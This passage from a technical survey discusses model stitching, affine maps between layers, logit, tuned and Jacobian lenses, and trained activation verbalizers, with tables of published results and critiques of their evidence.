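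A finer task gives stronger evidence of shared information. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups, and with very few exceptions, joins did at least as well on the groups as on the classes. Next-token prediction is finer still, since a language model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens. A map that sends everything to ten points would fail badly at it. So the GPT-2 models that Chen and colleagues joined are better evidence than any ten-class result, even though next-token loss also leaves out whatever doesn't affect the prediction.

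Accuracy can show which cue the source network used only if the test data separate the possible cues. It couldn't do so for the images where each digit had its own colour, because shape and colour both identified the digit. Photographs have the same problem whenever the background is correlated with the object, and nobody has a list of the cues in photographs.

### What layer matching repairs

Balogh and Jelasity recommend layer matching instead of task training. Layer matching uses no labels, so it can't learn an arbitrary pairing of colours with digits. Its target for a colour patch is whatever the digit network computes for the same patch, and there is no reason for that output to represent a particular digit. Layer matching can't be used on clustered noise, because there is no input to give the receiving network.

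They also compared layer matching with three similarity scores, using the accuracy of linear probes as the standard. In the sensitivity test, they removed more and more directions from a layer's activations and checked whether the dissimilarity measured by each method grew as probe accuracy fell. In the specificity test, they compared layers at all positions across networks trained from different starting weights. A method should rate layers with similar probe accuracy as similar, whichever network they are from. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation over three datasets and two architectures, where 1 is perfect agreement.

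| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer matching, by accuracy | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.98 |
| Linear CKA | 0.63–0.90 | 0.86–0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78–0.95 | 0.42–0.91 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.72–0.86 | about 0–0.99 |

Layer matching was the most consistent. But probe accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can read off the class, so these tests favor methods that track class information. They can't show whether a method detects differences in other information.

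Results on accuracy are also mixed. Hernandez and colleagues couldn't get high accuracy from layer-matched maps even after 30 rounds of training, compared with 4 rounds for the task-trained maps. Csiszárik and colleagues saw accuracy collapse at some layers of ResNet-20. Balogh and Jelasity computed the best map directly instead of training it step by step, which may explain part of the difference.

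Layer matching has a blind spot near the output. Let $v$ be the receiving activation, $\mu$ its average, and $m_y$ its average over inputs of class $y$. The total variance splits into a part within classes and a part between them:

$$\mathbb{E}\|v-\mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|v-m_y\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|m_y-\mu\|^2 .$$

If the source encodes only the class, the best possible map outputs the class average $m_y$, and its $R^2$ is the between-class share of the variance. That might be 0.10 in an early layer, where activations for images of the same class still differ greatly. In the last layers of a good classifier, where each class's activations cluster tightly, it might be 0.95, even though the source and receiving layer share only the class. Subtracting each class's average from the activations before computing $R^2$ would reveal this.

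### Training on inputs that the source can't tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues trace the problem to what each network ignores. Unlike a network that recognizes shape, one that recognizes colour treats all red images alike, whatever their shapes. Ordinary stitching doesn't test for this difference because it uses only natural images, in which colour and shape cues occur together. Their method, invariance-aware stitching, changes the images used to train the map.

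For each training image $x$, they construct a second image $x'$ that the source layer can barely distinguish from it. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels in 200 small steps to reduce

$$\frac{\|f_{\leq i}(x') - f_{\leq i}(x)\|}{\|f_{\leq i}(x)\|}.$$

The map is then trained on the constructed images, with the receiving network's own response to $x'$ as the target, and tested on ordinary images. The source network gives nearly the same activation for $x'$ and $x$. If the receiving network also responds to them alike, the targets stay the same and so does the map. Otherwise, the map learns the wrong targets and does badly on the test.

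If the source recognizes only colour, the image constructed for a red image of a 0 could be red with meaningless specks. A network that recognizes shape won't detect a 0 in the specks, so the map never learns to connect red with 0.

The method works with any objective that takes its targets from the receiving network, such as layer matching, functional latent alignment (which compares all the layers from the join to the second-to-last) or matching the receiving network's output probabilities. It has no effect with true labels, because $x'$ has the same label as $x$. Athanasiadis and colleagues used this to check the constructed images. Training on them with labels gave about the same results as ordinary stitching, so the images had kept what the source needed to recognize the class.

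They measured agreement between the two networks' outputs as $p \cdot q / \max(p \cdot p,\, q \cdot q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the networks' class probabilities. They fed the same ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, with activations from four sources: the ResNet-18 itself, a copy trained from different starting weights, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network trained on images with a coloured pixel that indicated the class. This last network relied on the pixel and scored only slightly above chance on normal images.

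With ordinary stitching, all four sources agreed closely with the receiving network at the deep joins under every objective, including layer matching, as expected from the blind spot near the output. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement for the pixel-reading source soon fell to chance. Agreement for the other three fell more steeply the more their training differed from the receiving network's.

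In another experiment, the telltale pixels appeared only in the images used for the map, so neither network had seen them before. Ordinary stitching exploited them under every objective. Invariance-aware stitching mostly did not, although in transformers it still exploited them to some extent when the objective was to match output probabilities.

Balogh and Jelasity found in 2023 that ordinary networks stitch well with robust ones, which have learned to resist small image changes designed to cause errors. Under invariance-aware stitching, however, the two types differed clearly, and pairs of robust networks were the most similar.

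These results are good evidence that the method detects reliance on different cues. It is harder to say whether it measures similarity correctly in general, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true answer to compare it with. The constructed images start from noise and look unlike anything in the training data. Two networks could respond alike to every natural image but differently to these, and the method would measure them as dissimilar. It did measure some dissimilarity between networks that differed only in their starting weights.

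No objective was best in every case. Layer matching most reliably prevented the use of unseen cues in a small transformer, while matching output probabilities usually gave the highest agreement in transformers. In a larger transformer, however, matching output probabilities failed even when the network was joined to itself. All the experiments used image classifiers. Applying the method to language models would require another way to construct the inputs, because text consists of separate tokens that can't be changed in small steps.

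### Reading a success or a failure

Task training and layer matching fail in different ways, so their results are more informative together. The table assumes an affine map and held-out test data.

| Task training | Layer matching | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds, also within classes | On this data, the source linearly predicts most of what the receiving layer holds |
| Succeeds | Succeeds only between classes | The source holds the class, and possibly nothing else in common |
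| Succeeds | Fails | The source holds enough for the task, but the mapped activations may be unlike real ones |
| Fails | Succeeds | Training went wrong, or the remaining error affects the output |
| Fails | Fails | No good map has turned up, for any of several reasons |

Task training lets the map use any activation that produces the right answers, including unnatural ones, so failure is stronger evidence than success. Balogh and Jelasity still consider it suitable for showing that two layers are not functionally similar. If the map can't produce the right answers even with this freedom, the layers are probably incompatible under an affine map.

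This holds only if training found the best map available, which it did not when Mai and colleagues joined two vision models after layer 2. Smith and colleagues note that joining can also fail, even when the layers are alike, because the source network is less accurate at its own task than the receiving network is at its own.

A real failure also doesn't show that the source lacks the information. In the toy XOR network, the input held all the information about $h$, but no affine map could extract it.

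## What changes when one side of the map is an input or output layer?

The input and output layers are the only layers of a network whose contents we know in advance, namely the input and the network's answer. A map from the input layer uses nothing that the source network has computed, so the map and the receiving network do all the computation. A map from the output layer can use the source network's answer, but it can use the steps that led to that answer only if the output still contains information about them.

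### Processing cannot add information

Let $Y$ be anything we might want to predict about an input $x$, such as its class or a receiving network's activation for it. Each layer of the source computes its activation from the previous layer's alone, so

$$I(Y;x) \;\geq\; I(Y;h_1) \;\geq\; \dots \;\geq\; I(Y;h_m),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data-processing inequality. To see why it holds, suppose that some map $T$ predicts $Y$ from $h_{i+1} = f_{i+1}(h_i)$. Then $T \circ f_{i+1}$ predicts $Y$ equally well from $h_i$. If the map may be any function, the best possible score never rises with depth, and no layer beats the input.

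The argument fails for affine maps because $T \circ f_{i+1}$ is usually not affine. The best affine score can rise with depth when the layers make existing information easier to extract, as in the XOR example.

In a transformer, the inequality applies to the residual streams of all tokens together. A single token's stream can gain information from earlier tokens through attention. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had a language model describe its own activation for the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The descriptions were first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander. So a map that reads one token's vector may improve with depth because the vector holds more information, or because the same information is easier to read.

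### The input layer as a baseline

The inequality suggests a control for any map from a deeper layer. Train a second map of the same family, on the same data and into the same receiving layer, but starting from the source's input. Then compare the two:

$$G_i = R^2_i - R^2_0 .$$

If a flexible map scores 0.80 from both layer 12 and the input, the layer 12 score is not evidence that the source computes anything relevant. With a sufficiently flexible and well-trained map, $G_i$ will never be positive, which is another reason to prefer simple maps. If an affine map scores 0.70 from layer 12 and 0.15 from the input, the first 12 layers have made the quantity much easier to read. Layers with random weights can also do this, so an untrained copy of the source is a useful second baseline.

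For language models, the input baseline has to include the whole prompt. Chat prompts usually end with the same formatting token, so the last token's embedding is identical for all of them, and a map from it scores 0, which any deeper layer beats. But concatenating the embeddings of a 200-token prompt, at 4,096 numbers per token, gives 819,200 inputs, and an affine map with that many would overfit badly. Averaging the embeddings over the prompt is a workable compromise, though it discards word order.

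When a map is scored by the stitched network's accuracy, the score also depends on the receiving network's own abilities. A map from the source's input to the receiving network's input keeps the whole receiving network, so the stitched network may do well whatever the source is. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after a join can add information that the mapped activation did not hold. This risk is greatest when activations enter a language model's first layers.

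### Reading a middle layer through the output

A language model normalizes its final activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step to a middle layer. If $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the model's real output is

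$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} u_k\Big]\,W_U ,$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. In stitching terms, the source and the receiving network are the same model, the receiving layer is the last one, and the map leaves the activation unchanged.

*How to track your tangent space* (2026) argues that a middle layer should make sense in the output's coordinates because the network eventually has to express its result in them, and the easiest way to do so is to organize concepts that way throughout. There is good evidence that some models do this even for intermediate steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applied the logit lens to models that process filler tokens before answering, instead of writing out their reasoning. The lens's highest-ranked number tokens at the filler positions could be matched with the true intermediate values, which showed where in the calculation the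 model had gone wrong.

The lens fails on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that its top prediction was often the latest input token at more than half of the layers in BLOOM and OPT-125M. The lens is also biased towards certain tokens. Averaged over many texts, its token probabilities at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's output probabilities by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they used differed by only 0.0068 bits.

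They give two reasons. The later layers' updates may be far from zero on average, so leaving them out shifts the activation to values the output step doesn't normally receive. The coordinates also drift with depth, partly because a few dimensions have very large values at some layers but not at others.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for both problems with an affine map at each layer:

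$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}\big[h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell\big]\,W_U .$$

The constant $b_\ell$ represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts layer $\ell$'s coordinates into the last layer's. Training starts from the identity map and minimizes the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's output. This is task training with the model's predictions as labels instead of the true next tokens, so it doesn't favor a map that predicts the next token better than the model does.

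The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens, and with far less bias, in every model family tested. A map fitted at one layer of Pythia 12B also worked at neighbouring layers with little loss. On conversations, maps fitted to LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as maps fitted to Vicuna itself.

They also checked whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the direction whose removal from the activation changes the lens's output most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the activation's component along it to its average value. Then they removed each direction from the activation inside the model and ran the remaining layers to see how its output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation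 of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

In the second check, they replaced the activation's components along the ten most important directions with values from another text, then compared the resulting change in the lens's prediction with the change in the model's. The two changes agreed more at later layers. At every layer of Pythia 160M, they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

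### What the network has not yet computed

These checks are good evidence that the lens reads information the model later uses. They can't show that the model has already reached the prediction the lens displays, because the lens's affine map could have done some of the reasoning itself. An affine map can't compute XOR, but it can look things up and add evidence, which is enough for many steps of reasoning.

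Take the prompt "The capital of the country that borders Portugal is". Suppose a middle layer holds one direction for Spain and another for the fact that the question is about a capital, and that later layers combine them into "Madrid". A map trained to match the final output could assign these contributions to the logits:

| Token | From the Spain direction | From the capital direction | Total |
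|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Spain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lens then shows "Madrid" at a layer where the model has only worked out "Spain". This correctly predicts the output but misrepresents what the layer has computed, and it hides the step through Spain. Both causal checks could still succeed, because removing the Spain direction changes the lens and the model in the same way. The logit lens isn't trained, so it can't learn such an association, and it would show "Spain" if the model stores that word in output coordinates.

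Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), tuned lenses made answers readable at earlier layers, as expected. For geography questions at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the measure of readability rose from 0.26 to 0.70. But when the two lenses were used to pick the best layer for a steering vector, the logit lens was right or nearly right for four of five kinds of question, and the tuned lens for only one. For analogies, the layer picked with the tuned lens was three below the best, and steering there had 8% of the best layer's effect. The test covered only one model and five kinds of question, but it shows that the lens that predicts the model's output better can be the worse guide to where an intervention will work.

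An affine lens can also miss components that contribute to the answer indirectly. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that some attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, write something that points to the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it, so they score low under both lenses. Training a lens also doesn't always make its readings more interpretable. At image positions in vision-language models, the tuned lens in *LatentLens* (2026) gave 1.8 percentage points more interpretable readings than the logit lens for one model pair and fewer for the other three. A likely reason is that these models rarely have to predict a word at those positions.

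Running an activation through the model's later layers recovers more of the final prediction than an affine map does. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted activations into an unrelated prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. From layer 10 upwards, this beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Their tuned lens was trained to match the final layer's activation, so it may have been weaker than one trained on the output distribution. Because the later layers keep computing, a success shows what the model can still work out from an activation, which may be more than the activation represents explicitly.

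### Measuring effects instead of fitting predictions

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, obtain the map in a different way. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a middle activation changes the final activation, at the same token and at all later ones, and averages this over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t .$$

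Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the usual output step gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The Jacobian lens includes only effects that pass through the model's own layers, whereas the tuned lens can use any correlation between the activation and the output. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from how the model uses it in one context. In the Spain example, the effect on "Madrid" would count only to the extent that it occurs across ordinary text.

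When a prompt asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it showed the predicted next token instead. This is direct evidence that the last layers leave out some of what the middle layers hold.

The Jacobian lens is also limited at the input end, where its readings are mostly uninterpretable for roughly the first third of the layers. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, although the paper extends it to longer phrases. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies the lens to several versions of one model, treats its readings as descriptions and not as evidence that the model uses the information. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, on the forum LessWrong, adds that the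 method finds variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

Another LessWrong post, *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, found that even with the J lens's best setting, the target token's median rank was roughly 100 times worse than with the logit lens. An earlier apparent success had come from predicting commas and spaces everywhere. GPT-2 is a hard test because the logit lens works unusually well on it, but the result shows that the J lens isn't better on every model.

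### Naming an image classifier's features in words

Lenses keep to one network. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, map the last features of an image classifier, just before its classification step, to the final image features of CLIP. CLIP also has a text encoder, trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. After the mapping, any phrase can therefore be compared with the classifier's features:

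$$s(x,t) = \cos\big(f(x)M + b,\; E_{\mathrm{text}}(t)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's feature vector and $t$ is a phrase such as "red food". The affine map is fitted by layer matching on ImageNet photographs, without labels. In many pairs of vision models, such a map explained more than 60% of the variance, and about a fifth of the ImageNet training images was enough to fit it.

The method let classifiers sort images into categories they had never been taught. Vision transformers trained without any labels reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 broad categories. The models also beat chance on textures and shapes, but most were barely better than guessing on written digits. Moayeri and colleagues report that most models beat CLIP at naming colours, but the test had only 11 plain patches, one per colour, so each patch changes accuracy by about nine percentage points.

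They also reversed the direction. They took the vector that a classifier uses to recognize each ImageNet class, mapped it to CLIP's space and had a language model turn it into one word. For three models, human raters judged 92% to 95% of the words relevant to pictures of the class.

Some of this may come from CLIP rather than the classifier. If the classifier's last features encoded only the class, layer matching would map every lobster photograph to CLIP's average vector for lobsters. That average is presumably close to "red food" because CLIP has learned about cooked lobsters, so the classifier would seem to represent "red food" even though it doesn't.

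Moayeri and colleagues found some evidence against this extreme case. When they ranked the images within the lobster class by similarity to "red food", uncooked lobsters came last, so the features do hold some detail beyond the class. But these are examples chosen for display. Their larger test, on 28 attributes of images in ten classes, doesn't separate the two explanations. The similarities predicted the attributes with an average AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was highest for parts of objects and lowest for colours, as one would expect if much of the signal came from the class, since nearly all trucks have wheels but they come in many colours. Repeating the measurement within each class would help to separate the explanations.

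Moayeri and colleagues also trained the map to classify ImageNet images by comparing the mapped features with CLIP's text vectors for the class names. Layer matching was about 5 points less accurate than this version on tasks related to ImageNet but 11 points more accurate on unrelated tasks, so it is the better choice for finding out what the features contain beyond the class.

Neither objective measures what the classifier uses. Moayeri and colleagues suggest a third, which they did not try. It would fit the map so that CLIP's text vectors reproduce the classifier's own class scores. This would need no images and might preserve the classifier's behaviour more faithfully. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) keeps the affine map to CLIP but applies it to an image constructed to bring out the features that decided the classification, and then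 ranks candidate descriptions from a language model and a vision-language model. This shows what the classifier uses better than mapping all the features at once. However, it still relies on a map that may add CLIP's associations, and the constructed images may not resemble those used to fit the map.

### The final hidden states of two language models

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) use an affine map to take a source language model's final activation to that of a receiving model. The receiving model's unembedding matrix then turns the result into a token. They fitted the map by ridge regression on 4,000 texts, matching tokens by where they end in the text so that the models could have different vocabularies. The table gives percent accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where guessing gets 25%.

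| Source → receiving model | Source alone | Receiving model alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3.2-1B | 70 | 42 | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 | 28 |
| Llama-3-8B → Gemma-3-270M | 58 | 22 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-270M → Llama-3-8B | 22 | 58 | 20 |

The joined model is never more accurate than the source, however good the receiving model is, which makes sense, since none of the receiving model's layers run. The 1-billion-parameter receiving model contributed only its output vocabulary to the joined model that answered 69% of the questions, so it did not learn to answer them itself.

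Generating free text was harder. The better pairs wrote coherent answers, which two language-model judges scored at 3.9 to 4.7 out of 10, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models on their own. Pairs whose source model had fewer than 2 billion parameters failed even when the two models had identical vocabularies. Among 23 pairs of larger models, text quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two models split text into the same tokens. This overlap can't fully explain the quality, because joining Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-14B gave a score of 4.13 in one direction and 1.86 in the other, with the same overlap.

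A short calculation shows why preserved behaviour at this point reveals so little about earlier layers. Let $z_f$ and $z_g$ be the two models' final normalized activations and $W_f$ and $W_g$ their unembedding matrices. Suppose that the models share a vocabulary and give every token the same probability after every prompt. Then their logits can differ only by a constant for each prompt. If $P$ subtracts the average logit, we have $z_g W_g P = z_f W_f P$, and therefore

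$$z_g = z_f \, W_f P\,(W_g P)^{\dagger},$$

provided that the rows of $W_g P$ are linearly independent. So two models that predict alike must have linearly related final activations, whatever happens in the layers below. One could look an answer up and the other could derive it step by step. Real models agree only roughly, so the map is approximate, but similar predictions alone would produce much of what Gorbett and Jana observed.

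They fitted maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at different depths. The maps a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up all had 0% accuracy, and accuracy rose above zero only in the last one or two layers. From this they conclude that linear compatibility between models is a property of the output and is not evidence of shared reasoning.

The second part of that conclusion is right, but the zeros are weak evidence for the first. In the sweep, the mapped activation seems to go straight to the receiving model's unembedding matrix, skipping its remaining layers. Even a perfect map to layer 16 of the Llama model would then produce only what the logit lens shows there, which may well be unreadable. The sweep lacks the natural control, which is to decode the Llama model's own layer 16 activation in the same way. It also doesn't include a map from the input layer.

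Gorbett and Jana also report that the middle-layer maps fitted their training data to machine precision. An exact fit would make the zeros more striking, but it is practically impossible because each output had only a few thousand adjustable weights to fit about 1.55 million training pairs. The precision they report is probably a measure of how accurately the computer solved the regression equations.

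Studies that leave the receiving layers in place, or compare the activations directly, do find linear correspondence in the middle layers. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, for example, reports it in stitched GPT-2 models. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps between 11 models from five families at half depth, and these explained 48% of the variance on new prompts from the same subject. CKA at that depth averaged 0.84, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the prompts.

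## Which layers suit a language model that describes another model's activations?

To use a verbalizer, a researcher first runs the source network on some text and records one token's activation at layer $i$, the reading layer. The researcher then gives the verbalizer a prompt with a placeholder token and a question, such as "? Is this a positive sentiment?". At layer $j$, the inserting layer, the recorded activation replaces the placeholder's own:

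$$h^{g}_{j,p} \;\leftarrow\; T\big(h^{f}_{i,t}\big),$$

where $t$ is the token's position in the source text and $p$ the position of the placeholder. The verbalizer's remaining layers run as usual, and it writes an answer.

Inserting a source model's activation into the verbalizer's prompt amounts to stitching at a single position. The other tokens in the prompt keep their own activations, so the verbalizer can still process the question even if the inserted vector is unlike anything it normally produces. The verbalizer is often a copy of the source model, in which case many researchers insert the activation without a map. The layer the activation is read from limits what information the verbalizer can get, and the layer where it is inserted determines how many of the verbalizer's layers can process that information.

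### Inserting early or late

Patchscopes, the method of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, uses verbalizers with no special training. In one experiment, the verbalizer was a larger model from the same family as the source, with an affine map fitted between the two models' layers, and it had to name the token that the source would predict next. Pairs of layers at corresponding depths gave the highest precision, and inserting into an early layer of the larger model worked best. These findings conflict when the source layer is late, because the corresponding layer in the larger model is also late.

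A second experiment, which produced the "Alexander the Great" descriptions in the previous section, suggests why late insertion may do harm. The prompt contained three names with short descriptions, followed by a placeholder, and Vicuna 13B had to describe what the placeholder stood for. Across 400 well-known and obscure names, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's up to about layer 5, then slowly less similar.

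Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the placeholder causes the decline. Insertion at layer $j$ changes the placeholder's activation only from that layer on. In earlier layers, the placeholder still has the activation of an ordinary letter "x", and the tokens to its right draw on that activation through attention. Later tokens therefore take in information about the letter at two layers if the insertion is at layer 2, and at twenty layers if it is at layer 20.

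This problem can affect every word of the answer except the first word when the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts that word from the placeholder's own final activation. If the question comes after the placeholder, as it does for most trained verbalizers, the problem can also affect the question's tokens.

The evidence for this account is thin, though, consisting of sample outputs that seem to mix the two meanings. The experiment always inserted activations at the same layer it read them from, so the decline could equally come from reading later layers. A cleaner test would keep the reading layer fixed and vary the inserting layer.

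Some published Patchscopes results also reveal little about the inserting layer because of how researchers scored them. They tried every inserting layer and counted an answer as correct if any of them produced it. If each of 32 attempts had a 2% chance of succeeding and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed

$$1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 48\%$$

of the time. Real attempts at neighbouring layers are similar, so the inflation is smaller, but it can still be large. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran Patchscopes on six factual tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. With the lenient scoring, averaged over reading layers 1 to 15, accuracy was 38%. Reading only layer 15 and inserting only at the first layer, it was 10%. The change of reading layer may account for part of the drop.

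### Insertion into trained verbalizers

Training can teach a verbalizer to use vectors that its early layers would not normally receive. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024, which fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations that replace the placeholders at its first layer. They found that it worked best to read activations from the halfway layer and insert them at the first.

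*Activation Oracles* trained verbalizers on about a million examples of this kind, covering questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded tokens. The training used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the model. The prompt gave the number of the layer the activations came from, so one verbalizer could handle activations from several layers.

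In Llama-3.3-70B, inserting activations after the second layer gave about 10% lower training loss than inserting them after the first. Inserting them after the first layer also lowered performance by 1–11% on three tests of finding hidden information. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training loss was about the same for both layers. The researchers had expected LoRA to integrate a vector more easily further from the embeddings. The comparison covers only two adjacent layers, so it can't show how quickly performance would fall with later insertion.

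Inserting the vector after the second layer caused a separate problem. When the vector replaced the placeholder's activation, training made the original activation 100,000 times longer, compared with 20 times longer when the insertion was after the first layer. This is probably because replacement discards the original activation at the placeholder's position, so little in training keeps it small.

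The fix was to add the new vector $v$ to the placeholder's activation $h$ and give both the same length:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

An oversized $h$ would now persist into the later layers and overwhelm their updates, so training would tend to keep $h$ from growing too large. If $h$ and $v$ are at right angles, each contributes half of the result's squared length. The formula also lets one oracle read layers whose activations differ greatly in size. But it passes on only the direction of $v$, so any information in the length of $v$ is lost. And since the placeholder's activation remains in the sum, the oracle has to learn to ignore it.

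Replacing activations can also work. The version of the oracle built on Claude Haiku 3.5, which had all of its weights trained, replaced activations at the first layer and scaled them to a constant length. It did well on several of the same tests, but it differed in too many other ways to allow a comparison of insertion methods.

### Inserting below the first layer

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) avoids choosing an insertion layer by turning the activation into 64 "soft tokens", vectors that enter the verbalizer where word embeddings normally do. All of the verbalizer's layers process these vectors, so there are no earlier layers where later tokens could attend to an unmodified placeholder.

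The map that produces them is called an adapter. It first projects the activation to eight vectors of the verbalizer's width. Then 64 learned queries draw on those eight vectors through two attention blocks. The verbalizer can be a different model from the source, and each source layer needs its own adapter. Training has two stages:

1. The adapter learns to make the frozen verbalizer reproduce the source text up to the recorded token.
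2. The adapter and a LoRA on the verbalizer learn together to answer questions about the text.

A Qwen3-4B verbalizer given activations from Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.369 on BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference. Llama scored 0.379 on its own activations with the same method. A LoRA trained on Qwen's own activations scored 0.346 on Llama's after training only a new adapter. Much of the verbalizer's training can therefore be reused for a new source model, but the adapter has to be retrained.

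This adapter is nonlinear and has about 241 million parameters, so it could compute things that the source never does, like the nonlinear map in the XOR example. The controls address a related worry, that the verbalizer answers without using the activation. With the adapter's output removed, the fine-tuned verbalizer still did fairly well on classification but much worse on facts and summaries. Getting facts about a particular text right therefore depended on the activation, but all of those facts were in the text that the source had just processed.

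### Reading depth and the recovery of text

*Activation Oracles* describes oracles trained on activations from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the source model's depth. It reports that accuracy on yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline concerned a given politician, was steady across those depths and at 33% and 66%, which were not used in training. Accuracy was much lower at 0% and 10%.

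The early layers may have given poor results because the recorded token holds little about the text at that depth, or because the oracle never trained on such layers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* gives evidence for the first explanation. It trained separate adapters for layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B, and the early ones still did worst. Layer 27 of 36 did slightly better than the others on two measures of word and character overlap.

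*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), by partly the same team, contains the largest comparison of reading layers. The paper's own method, AVPO, separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. An inverter, with the same kind of adapter, reconstructs the source text from the activation of the text's last token. A separate language model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. If the answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the information was already missing from the reconstruction.

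After ordinary training, AVPO samples eight reconstructions of each text and scores them on whether they support correct answers and preserve names and numbers. It then trains the inverter to favor high-scoring reconstructions over low-scoring ones. Up to six rounds raised the score of a Qwen3-4B inverter reading Llama activations from 0.389 to 0.624. One language model both supplied most of the reward and judged the test, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. In a second test with a different judge, AVPO still identified the intent of harmful requests better than the other methods.

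The texts had at most 64 tokens and included news, encyclopedia entries, scientific writing and chat messages. The table shows the best of the six layers tested for each method, chosen on validation data. It also shows each method's average score, from 0 to 1, on questions about the gist and the details. SelfIE is another untrained method. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last is 31 in Llama-3.1-8B and 39 in Mistral-Small-24B.

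| Method | Inserts at | Best layer, Llama | Score | Best layer, Mistral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Second layer | 21 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.02 |
| SelfIE | Second layer | 27 | 0.12 | 19 | 0.04 |
| Activation oracle | Second layer | 27 | 0.42 | 19 | 0.50 |
| LatentQA | First layer | 27 | 0.48 | 39 | 0.52 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, Qwen3-4B | Soft tokens | 31 | 0.44 | 39 | 0.43 |
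| AVPO, source model as inverter | Soft tokens | 31 | 0.61 | 39 | 0.59 |
| AVPO, Qwen3-4B as inverter | Soft tokens | 31 | 0.62 | 34 | 0.64 |

Patchscopes and SelfIE scored too low for their best layers to be informative. The trained methods all did poorly at early layers. Zhao and colleagues appear to have trained a separate oracle for each reading layer, since their computing budget matches six runs per source model. If so, the oracles' poor results at early layers can't be due to a lack of training on those layers.

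At late layers, LatentQA and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* stayed level or kept improving, whereas the activation oracle got worse at Llama's final layer and did best halfway through Mistral. The oracle's lack of a map can't be the whole reason, because LatentQA has none either. LatentQA replaces the placeholder with the activation and keeps the activation's length, while the oracle discards the length and adds the activation to the placeholder. They also differ in learning rate and in the layer where they insert the activation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But it does show that the best layer to read from depends partly on the verbalizer.

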